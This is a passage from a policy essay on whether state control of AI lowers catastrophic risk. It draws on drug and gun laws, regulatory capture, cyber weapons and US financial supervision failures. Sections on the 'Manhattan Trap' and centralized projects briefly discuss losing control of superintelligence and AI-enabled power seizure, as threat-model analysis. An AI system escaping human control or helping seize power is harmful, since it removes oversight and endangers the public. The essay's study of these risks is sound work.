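The best counterexamples to his model are laws that followed a scandal. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. A bill to strengthen drug regulation, stuck in Congress since 1933, became law in June 1938 and required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962 the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill before Congress that dealt largely with drug prices. It lost most of its price provisions, gained stronger ones on testing, and passed within about three months. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the government's approval. Both laws passed amid intense public attention, and few governments have had firmer control over a product before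 its sale.

Other widely publicised disasters led to much less government control. After a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut in December 2012, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate. After another school massacre in 2022, Congress passed a gun law, but it mostly tightened checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes. The law was very close to Campos's smallest acceptable measure. In Washington Monthly, the political scientist Danny Hayes explains that the press covers the subject heavily after a shooting, then moves on to fresher stories, and the public's attention follows.

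In the drug cases, but not the gun cases, hardly anyone wanted to defend the product at fault, the parties were not already fighting over it, an agency existed to receive the new powers, and a bill was waiting. The drug cases fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window that opens when a proposal is ready, and they are the main reason to think that a crisis can create strong powers quickly. The Covid shutdowns, one of Aschenbrenner's precedents, show that a government can also act very fast without a bill ready, at least when it mostly has to spend money. A few famous cases cannot show how often crises lead to this kind of action, and people remember the disasters that changed the law better than those that didn't.

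Campos's model therefore describes ordinary American lawmaking fairly well, but it needs a third scenario for a disaster with an obvious culprit and an available remedy. He was writing about whether governments would act before 2030, so much depends on whether AI causes such a disaster by then, and whether that disaster is small enough to learn from.

Even a strong law passed in a crisis may leave most details undecided at first. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed American financial regulation after the crash, left many of them to agencies. Lavertu cites a newspaper report from that summer in which a finance lobbyist estimated that the law settled at most a quarter of the details. The Consumer Bankers Association had stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the rule-writing, and a consumer lobbyist expected to lose the advantage of public outrage.

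### Many agreements in a row

*Implementation*, a 1973 book by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, is about what happens after the vote. They studied a federal programme to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California. It had money and almost everybody agreed with its aims, but after years it had achieved very little. They traced the failure to the number of separate agreements, 70 by their count, that the programme needed from federal offices, the city, the port and others.

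Suppose that a programme needs *n* agreements in a row, and that each has the same chance *p* of coming through, whatever happens with the others. The chance that all of them do is:

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

If a programme needs 20 agreements, each with an independent 95% chance, the chance of getting all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance falls below half at the fourteenth agreement. If the programme needs 70 agreements, the chance is under 3%, and even at 99% each it is only 49%. Profwork's *Can Implementation Work?* quotes the resulting advice that people should normally expect that "new programs will fail to get off the ground".

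That would make nearly all government action a miracle, and critics concluded that something was wrong with the model. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and argued that the model fits only one special case. In practice, agreements depend on one another and people who meet a refusal try again. Elinor Bowen had relaxed the assumption of independence in 1982, allowing for persistence, for bundling several agreements into one negotiation, and for bandwagons, in which early agreements make later ones easier. Small changes of this kind transform the answer:

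| Assumption about the 20 agreements | Chance that all come through |
|---|---|
| 95% each, one try | 36% |
| 95% each, with a second try after a refusal | 95% |
| 95% each, bundled into four negotiations | 81% |
| 95% for the first five, then 99% as others join in | 67% |
| 80% each, one try | 1% |
| 80% each, with up to three tries | 85% |

These figures are illustrative too, and somewhat generous, because an office that has refused once is more likely to refuse again. Repeated tries also take time. Twenty consecutive agreements that take two months each would need more than three years even if every first request succeeded, which matters if the technology is changing every few months.

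Bowen's list of tactics includes cutting the policy down until everyone accepts it. This makes a programme more likely to start, but the reduced version may no longer achieve what its designers wanted. Bargaining can therefore improve the odds of implementation while reducing control.

### Expertise, information and capture

An agency with legal powers still has to understand what it regulates. Bendor and Moe (1985) describe the economist William Niskanen's argument that bureaucrats have an advantage over legislators because they have a near monopoly on information about what their work costs. A company has the same advantage over its regulator. If only the company's engineers can design a meaningful test, the agency will probably use the company's test, even if no one has bribed or threatened an official.

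George Stigler, another economist, argued in 1971 that industries actively seek regulation. Politicians can give them subsidies, keep out newcomers, hamper substitutes and support prices in return for votes and money. An industry with a lot at stake organizes more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Some of Stigler's evidence came from American states' weight limits on lorries in the 1930s, which tended to be tighter where railways had more to lose from road competition. This is the classic theory of regulatory capture. Capture need not involve new laws. The legal scholar Lawrence Baxter cites evidence that industry dominates the writing of rules in several important areas of social regulation, and that in many cases nobody takes part on behalf of the public.

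Accusations of regulatory capture are hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out three requirements. First, accusers must say what the public interest requires, clearly enough that evidence could prove them wrong. Second, they must show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Third, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. A weak AI rule would not by itself meet this standard, since legislators may sincerely believe that speed matters more than caution. Nor would a rule that the big developers like, since it might also serve the public.

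Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the industry reduces the benefits of regulation but does not eliminate them. A government keeps some control under weak capture, so evidence of industry influence does not justify forecasting that the government will have no control.

Officials can also hold back from using powers they have. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that American agencies try to escape control by Congress, the president and the courts by rushing to finish a rule when the political climate favours it and delaying when it doesn't. A long wait for a rule may therefore be deliberate, in which case it is weak evidence about the agency's competence.

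Presidents can also delay enforcement. In April 2024 Congress passed a law, as part of a foreign aid package, that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The subject got a lot of attention, both parties supported the law, the penalties were heavy and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) argues more generally that policies solve problems only when people behave differently. Americans kept using TikTok, and ByteDance did not give up majority ownership of the American business until January 2026, a year after the deadline.

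## Why can a government in control leave the risk unchanged or raise it?

Even if a government has completed every step in the last section and companies follow its orders, whether a catastrophe becomes less likely depends on what officials want. They may want faster growth, secrecy or a military lead, and in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon refused to accept limits on how it used the company's models. They may guard against the wrong hazard, for example by stopping spies from stealing a model when the greater danger is how the model itself behaves. If they work in secret, they lose the outside scientists, journalists and legislators who might have caught a mistake. A race with another country may push them to hurry, and they may create the danger themselves by building a weapon or paying for the research. Two more problems are known from finance and nuclear power: moral hazard, in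 which people take bigger risks because others will bear the losses, and agencies that promote the industry they regulate.

### A model of when a government adopts a safeguard

One inequality covers most of these reasons. A government adopts a safeguard only if

*w* · *L* · *p* · *e* > *a* · *B*

Here *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, *p* is its probability, and *e* is the fraction of that probability that the safeguard removes, so *L* · *p* · *e* is the expected harm that the safeguard prevents. *B* is the benefit of the technology, and *a* is the share of that benefit that the safeguard removes. The share of the loss that the government counts is *w*. It will be small if most of the victims would be foreigners or people not yet born, or if the disaster would probably come after today's officials have left office.

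Suppose *L* = 1,000, *p* = 0.02, *e* = 0.5 and *a* · *B* = 3. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 10 and costs 3, so a government that counts the whole loss adopts it. A government that counts a tenth of the loss sees a benefit of 1 and refuses. One that counts half sees a benefit of 5 and adopts it. The decision changes when the share counted, *w*, is 0.3.

| Government's position | *w* | *p* | *e* | *a* · *B* | *w* · *L* · *p* · *e* | Decision |
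|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It counts a tenth of the loss | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | Refuses |
| It counts half of the loss | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | Adopts |
| It counts half, but thinks the danger is a quarter as likely | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | Refuses |
| It counts half, but a rival will build the technology without the safeguard | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | Refuses |
| It counts everything, but fears that delay will hand a rival the lead | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | Refuses |

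Every government in the table could enforce the safeguard if it chose to, so a forecast of state control would be correct in all five rows, but the risk falls in only one of them.

The inequality takes the danger as given, so it leaves out governments that create it. Suppose a state programme raises the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 5%, and officials then adopt a safeguard that halves it. They can truthfully say that the safeguard works, but the probability is now 2.5%, which is higher than the 2% it would have been if the government had done nothing.

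The model crudely treats a government as one person with a fixed *w*. Voters and courts can raise *w*, as the public did after the drug scandals of 1937 and 1962. The value of *w* also seems unlikely to matter much for human extinction. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who reasons that anything that threatens all of humanity also threatens every nation's survival. Even a US government that cared only about Americans would count more than 300 million deaths if everyone on Earth died. Such a government would be more likely to refuse a safeguard because it thought the danger remote or feared a rival than because its *w* was low.

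### Cyber weapons

Belfield gave cyber weapons as his example of governments directing other people's work. He said that people in the late 1990s expected the private sector to lead. Contractors and criminals still carry out much of the work, but the major states hold most of the power and were responsible for all the largest attacks. His examples were Stuxnet (which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges), the espionage of 2016, WannaCry and NotPetya.

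This claim about who is in charge has held up well, and Belfield did not present it as evidence about safety. But the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks did enormous harm to ordinary organizations, and the US government blames North Korea for the first and Russia for the second. Both used EternalBlue, code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. eWeek reports that a group backed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) allegedly created it, and that hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers stole it. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, describes the code only as possibly the NSA's.

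Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organizations had not installed it by May, when WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. In June, attackers hid NotPetya in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it encrypted the hard drives of the computers it reached. The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Even so, the drug company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx $400 million, the French construction company Saint-Gobain $384 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

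Both governments controlled less than they seemed to. If the attribution to the NSA is right, American officials could choose to keep the flaw secret, but they lost control of the code that exploited it. The Russian military could choose Ukraine as a target, but the damage spread beyond it. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the White House called the attack "reckless".

It is harder to say how much of the harm to blame on the NSA's secrecy. Criminals might have found the flaw themselves, and organizations that ignored the fix share the blame. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so it would have done some damage without EternalBlue. Still, earlier disclosure would have given everyone longer to install the fix. The model fits the case fairly well, since the agency would have given up a valuable source of intelligence by disclosing the flaw, and other people bore most of the eventual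 losses.

The United States already had a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies that attack computers and agencies that defend them decide together whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that the government created the process in 2010, kept it secret until 2014 and released the rules in 2016, after a lawsuit. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that in the early years only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and did so internally.

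The Trump administration published new rules in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) connected their release to concern about lost government hacking tools that attackers had recently used widely. The rules put the National Security Council in charge and gave priority to the public's interest and to critical infrastructure, unless the government could show an overriding need to use a flaw. Congress later required annual reports to its intelligence committees. Only that reporting duty is set in law, so a president can change the rest of the process.

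These changes improved the procedure, but there is little evidence on whether they lowered the risk. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had first considered in earlier years. It does not collect information on how many the makers then fixed, and it has not published how many flaws it kept. Flaws that agencies buy under a confidentiality agreement are exempt from review. Zero Day also cites a 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws sold to the government. Those flaws generally lasted seven years or more before somebody reported or accidentally removed them.

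AI is now finding flaws faster. Daniel (2026) and the cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey argue in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in flaws requires changes to the American process. The government also has a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the response to such flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the programme's promises were overblown but that it could help organizations decide what to fix first.

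### Redirected rules and extra money

Tabarrok, who doubted that an AI Manhattan Project was inevitable, argued in 2024 that people worried about AI catastrophes should not want government control either. In the model's terms, he expects *w* to be tiny, because most of the harm from an existential catastrophe falls outside any one country and after the next election. As evidence he cites public debt and climate change, whose burdens governments have readily left to other people. He also thinks *a* · *B* will be large for anything with military uses. A government might therefore restrict companies while racing to put AI into its own weapons.

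Tabarrok does not think successful campaigning would solve this, because officials and interest groups can redirect a law after it passes. At a May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. One senator quoted Altman's written warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence and suggested Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Tabarrok's main example is the American environmental movement of the 1970s, which won powerful laws, including one that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects. By his account, oil and gas projects and highways later got exemptions while solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail did not, so a law meant to protect the environment now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels.

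This is good evidence that a safety law can end up serving other purposes. The hearing is weaker evidence, since senators' questions are a sign of attention but a poor guide to what a law would contain. A reader objected that the Biden administration had chosen Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, for a senior post at its new AI safety institute, which would be surprising if governments reliably neglected safety. The same reader added that regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions. Because companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, rules that slow them would also slow the military, whether or not officials intend it.

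Campos warned about state money because he expected governments to back a few labs to help them move faster than China. He was wary of encouraging states to think about AGI at all, but if they were going to spend anyway, he wanted to steer the money towards safety research. His argument depends on how much state money would speed up research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) observes that corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". A government that added a billion dollars to that would barely change the speed of research, but seizing most of the country's chips for a crash programme might change it a great deal.

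### The Manhattan Trap

The strongest reason for a government to build superintelligence quickly is fear that a rival will do so first. Corin Katzke, who had predicted soft nationalization in earlier work with Deric Cheng, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford argue that racing out of this fear is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that a country would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

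One reason is that a government project could provoke a war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The project could avoid this in only three cases. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing. It might not know about the project, but very large data centres are hard to hide. Or it might think it could win the race itself, but a close race leaves nobody any time for safety. If the rival's spies can steal the research, the project loses its lead, and if they cannot, an attack becomes more tempting.

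The next danger is losing control of the system. Gaining an advantage over every other military, including those with nearly equal AI, probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. A race also moves money and staff away from that work. The last danger is that a project could succeed and still destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's people, and a fast, secret project allows no public input.

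Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a perfectly rational government makes the world more dangerous. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If a Chinese project would also carry a 10% chance of losing control, the overall chance of losing control is 2% if the United States holds back and 10% if it builds. The government has full control over its own decision, and that decision increases the risk of extinction fivefold.

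They nevertheless believe that the two countries can cooperate, because the choice is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| A state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, a state does better by holding back when 10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above one in nine. Monitoring could be quite unreliable and still provide that much confidence. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone, which is 2 here. If that payoff were 9, the state would need *q* above one half. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did, and the choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects a democratic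 victory to go well, could reasonably set the payoff high, while the argument about war and lost control supports setting it low.

Monitoring is also difficult in practice because inspectors who can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may learn other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is manageable for superintelligence because its largest training sites would be easy to spot and distinct from civilian AI. They concede that monitoring would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

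Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states could go to war, each believing it would win. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme meant to win that race could start it. Whether states would see it that way is uncertain, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

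Hendrycks and colleagues instead see the danger of attack as a possible deterrent. They propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that tries to seize AI dominance, much as nuclear powers deter a first strike. They think this threat could slow everyone down, provided that rivals can monitor each other's data centres and agree on how far they would escalate. A government could then reduce the risk by controlling what its rival builds, but the whole scheme depends on nobody misreading a cyberattack in a crisis.

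### The case for a centralized project

By the same inequality, government control might also help. When several Western companies compete, each loses customers by pausing. A single project loses none to a domestic competitor, so a safeguard costs it less. A safeguard is also more effective when it binds everyone who could build the system. Under one narrower design, only a single, closely monitored project could increase the computing power used in the first and largest stage of training. The project could not sell anything, and private companies would compete to build products on its models. This would end the race within the West without giving one organization the whole market.

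Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models without government help. She takes no position on whether centralization would be good, but proposes features that would make it safer. Engineers as well as leaders could order an emergency pause. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. These measures go well beyond President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report safety tests but not to run any particular one.

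A government could get some of these benefits without centralizing, by helping several companies with security or imposing the same pause rules on all of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, and tentatively guesses that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. It is also unclear how much a single project would cause China to speed up, or whether it would provoke larger and earlier attacks. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against concentrated power, concedes that coordinating on high safety standards would be harder with many separate projects.

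The main reply to concerns about concentration of power is that private control could be worse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that whoever first builds AGI ends up governing the world. A company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or its largest shareholders, and if the company became powerful enough to matter, its government would probably seize the project in a hurry. Forethought would therefore prefer a coalition of democratic governments that shared control from the start under a temporary agreement, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Such a coalition would also count more of the potential victims, which raises *w*. These reasons apply only in that scenario, and Forethought does not claim that a government project would be best overall.

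The effect on risk therefore depends largely on why the government sets up the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to stay willing to abandon rapid development if the evidence shows that they cannot build AGI safely. She expects the project's purpose to be reaching AGI before America's adversaries do, and warns that an incautious project could do more damage to national security than leaving AI development to the companies.

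## What did heavy state involvement in finance do for the risk of crises?

Governments license banks, insure their deposits, examine them, lend to them in emergencies and sometimes take them over. Few other private industries have had so much state involvement for so long. In three unusually well-documented American cases, companies failed under federal supervision, and investigators established in detail what officials could do, what they knew and what they did with that knowledge. Because these cases were chosen for their bad outcomes, they cannot show how often supervision works.

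### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a government agency. Congress turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968 and chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. Both buy mortgages from lenders, package many of them into securities, and promise to cover investors' losses if borrowers default. Before 2008 they paid no state or local income tax, could each borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury, and had to meet government targets for financing homes for lower-income people.

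In 1992 Congress created a separate regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). It could examine both companies and enforce rules on their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. But Congress set the minimum capital very low, at 2.5% of the assets the companies held and 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for others. Unlike the main bank regulators, OFHEO also needed Congress to approve its budget every year, and it had no power to wind up a failed company.

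OFHEO was slow to notice trouble, then became fairly strict. Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had misstated its profits, and in 2004 OFHEO found serious accounting faults at Fannie Mae too. OFHEO made both companies hold 30% more capital than the minimum, and in 2006 it stopped Fannie Mae from expanding its own mortgage holdings. This was real control, but it missed the main danger, because most of the later loan losses came from guarantees. From 2005, Fannie Mae guaranteed riskier mortgages to win back business from Wall Street. By the end of 2007, the two companies owned or guaranteed $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital.

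In March 2008, with the housing market falling, OFHEO cut the extra capital requirement from 30% to 20% so the companies could buy more mortgages. In July its director, James Lockhart, said both companies were adequately capitalized, the highest grade the rules allowed. Congress replaced OFHEO with a stronger agency at the end of that month. On 6 September the new agency put both companies into conservatorship, in which a regulator runs a company in place of its board.

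By 2012 the US Treasury had put about $187 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The companies recovered and had paid the Treasury about $300 billion by 2019, so taxpayers eventually came out ahead. But taxpayers had carried an enormous risk that they never agreed to and weren't paid to take.

### How a guarantee raises risk

The two companies' securities carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them. Investors assumed it would step in anyway, and it did. In 2005 the Federal Reserve economist Wayne Passmore estimated that this belief let the companies borrow about 0.4 percentage points more cheaply than similar private firms, but lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 points.

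Cheap borrowing of this kind encourages moral hazard. Suppose a company can spend $100 on a safe asset that will be worth $102, or on a risky one that is equally likely to be worth $112 or $84. The risky asset is the worse investment because it is worth $98 on average. The owners' choice depends on how much of their own money is in the company and whether somebody guarantees its debts.

| Owners' money | Borrowed money | Guarantee for lenders? | Owners' average payout, safe asset | Owners' average payout, risky asset | Owners choose |
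|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $95 | No | $7 | $3 | Safe |
| $5 | $95 | Yes | $7 | $8.50 | Risky |
| $20 | $80 | Yes | $22 | $18 | Safe |

Lenders without a guarantee would get only $84 if the risky asset did badly, so they would demand $106 when it did well. That leaves the owners $6 half the time and nothing otherwise. Lenders with a guarantee ask for $95 either way. The owners then keep $17 when the asset does well, and taxpayers pay $11 when it does badly. In this example, the owners choose the risky asset only if they have less than $8 of their own money at stake.

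Real managers have reputations and jobs to protect, so few gamble this coldly. But the example shows why guarantees should come with capital rules. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had very little capital and a guarantee that investors believed in. The government denied that the guarantee existed, so it never charged for it.

### The SEC and the investment banks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stockbrokers, mainly to protect their customers. Until 2004 the parent companies of the largest independent investment banks had no overall supervisor. That year the SEC created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Firms that joined could use their own mathematical models to calculate the capital of their brokerage arms. Joining also let them avoid restrictions that European Union law would otherwise have placed on their business in the EU. The SEC directly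 supervised five parent companies: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

The SEC had considerable powers on paper. It could inspect the parent companies and require regular financial reports. Each firm had to keep capital equal to at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and enough cash to last a year without unsecured loans. But thirteen people, working in teams of three, monitored the firms, and another seven inspected them.

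*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that SEC staff were aware of many of the problems at Bear Stearns. They knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits, that it had borrowed heavily, with assets about 33 times its capital, and that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. They also identified the kinds of risk that became the subprime mortgage crisis, but they made no effort to limit the bank's mortgage holdings or borrowing. Albert Kyle, the finance professor who advised the auditors, found no sign that staff had required the bank to raise more equity before March 2008, or even informally pressed it to. He thought they had acted as though they had no mandate to do so while its capital stayed above 10%.

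By its own figures, Bear Stearns met its capital requirement throughout, including in its last week. It had raised its liquid funds from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008. The SEC had based its liquidity rule on the assumption that a bank with good collateral could always borrow against it, though perhaps on worse terms. In mid-March, lenders refused to lend even against good collateral, and within days Bear Stearns agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent about $29 billion to make the sale possible and had recovered the money with interest by 2012.

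By the end of September, Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had come under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC closed the CSE programme. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", because the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the programme (Cox, 2008, *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*).

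The auditors did not try to establish what caused the collapse, so their findings cannot show that stricter supervision would have saved Bear Stearns. The programme did not clearly make things worse either. Some critics blame it for removing an old limit on borrowing, but the old rule let firms choose between two tests, only one of which limited debt. In 2009 Congress's audit office found that some of these banks had been at least as heavily indebted in the late 1990s. The programme probably left the danger about the same, while giving foreign regulators and perhaps investors a reason to think that someone was monitoring the banks.

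### Did supervisors lack powers or fail to use them?

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis, and its ten members split along party lines in January 2011. The six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis was avoidable. They said regulators had "ample power in many arenas" to protect the financial system and had chosen not to use it. They said the SEC could have required investment banks to hold more capital and could have stopped their risky practices.

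They made an exception for OFHEO, which they thought lacked the authority and capacity to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They partly blamed the companies' political influence, including $164 million of lobbying between 1999 and 2008, which looks much like regulatory capture.

Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought the majority had overstated the role of American regulation in the crisis. They noted that banks also failed in Britain, Germany and Iceland, under different laws and regulators, and that the American failures included commercial banks as well as investment banks. They explained the crisis mainly by a worldwide credit bubble, a housing bubble and large firms' concentrated bets on housing.

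The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed the government for doing too much. He counted about 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages in the United States by 2008, roughly half the total, and attributed most of them to federal housing policy. The majority answered that among loans to borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2% of those at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those that Wall Street had packaged into securities.

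These figures are strong evidence against Wallison's view that housing policy was the indispensable cause. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the implied guarantee helped create two enormous and fragile companies. The other three dissenters make a good point about causes, but it doesn't rebut the majority's point about supervisors' powers. Supervisors might have made Bear Stearns much safer and still faced a worldwide crisis.

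The SEC case falls between the two answers on the question of powers. A supervisor whose authority depends on a firm's consent has reason to avoid any order strict enough to make the firm leave. Officials who forecast that AI companies will accept voluntary testing should expect the same problem.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) could inspect Silicon Valley Bank, lower its ratings, issue formal notices requiring it to fix problems, and take enforcement action, all without the bank's consent. Congress had strengthened bank regulation after 2008, then relaxed it for middle-sized banks in 2018.

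The bank served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance.

The Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review confirms the figure critics most often quote. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about triple the number at similar banks, and four more on consumer protection. The findings covered the right subjects, including management, interest-rate risk and the ability to raise cash quickly. In mid-February 2023, staff named the bank to the Fed's board as an example of a large firm with significant risks.

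Supervisors responded slowly. Between 2017 and 2020, as the bank grew, the Fed cut the hours scheduled for supervising it by more than 40%. In 2021 it expanded the team from about 8 people to 20. The new team inherited satisfactory ratings and did not lower any until August 2022. By then the bank was failing its own tests of whether it could survive a sudden loss of funds, and its managers had responded partly by switching to less demanding assumptions. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, and the draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

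On 8 March the bank had announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on the 10th. Together that was about 85% of all deposits. By comparison, customers withdrew about $10 billion over eight days when Wachovia failed in 2008. The government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insured limit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) first estimated the cost at about $20 billion, and other banks paid for protecting the uninsured depositors. People with large deposits at other banks then had reason to expect the same protection, which is the start of an implied guarantee.

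Why supervisors waited is still in dispute. The 2023 reviewers blamed the bank's managers first, then a supervisory culture that sought consensus and kept gathering evidence, and also looser rules. After the 2018 law, the Fed raised the asset threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of the bank by at least three years. The reviewers estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short the following February. They added that it might have kept itself small enough to avoid those rules.

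In 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) reports its first findings, which Bowman announced in September. The review found that staff knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law did not cause the delays.

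Senators had already objected, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, that Bowman voted for the deregulation that earlier reviews partly blamed for SVB's failure. The Fed has not released the full Starling report. Its first instalment reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), so outsiders have little new evidence to check. The claim about delays also covers only one way the 2018 law could have contributed. Even if the law slowed no examiner, weaker rules could still have left the bank with fewer easily sold assets, though an ordinary liquidity rule probably would not have covered withdrawals on that scale.

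Starling's second instalment gave a different explanation. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports Bowman's testimony of 30 November that staff had taken substantial action but had not fixed the problems. The reviewers blamed the division of authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks. Of four people who had done the vice chair's job, three thought it carried executive powers and one did not. For a forecaster, this is worse news than a shortage of legal powers, which a legislature can fix by passing a law.

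### What deposit insurance and capital rules achieved

This doesn't mean that state involvement in banking has failed overall. Over 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, many after frightened customers lined up to withdraw their savings. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and nine insured banks failed that year. The government had also closed every bank in March 1933 and kept many weak ones shut, which may explain part of the drop. But insurance also removes the reason to rush to withdraw, because insured customers get their money back even if they arrive last.

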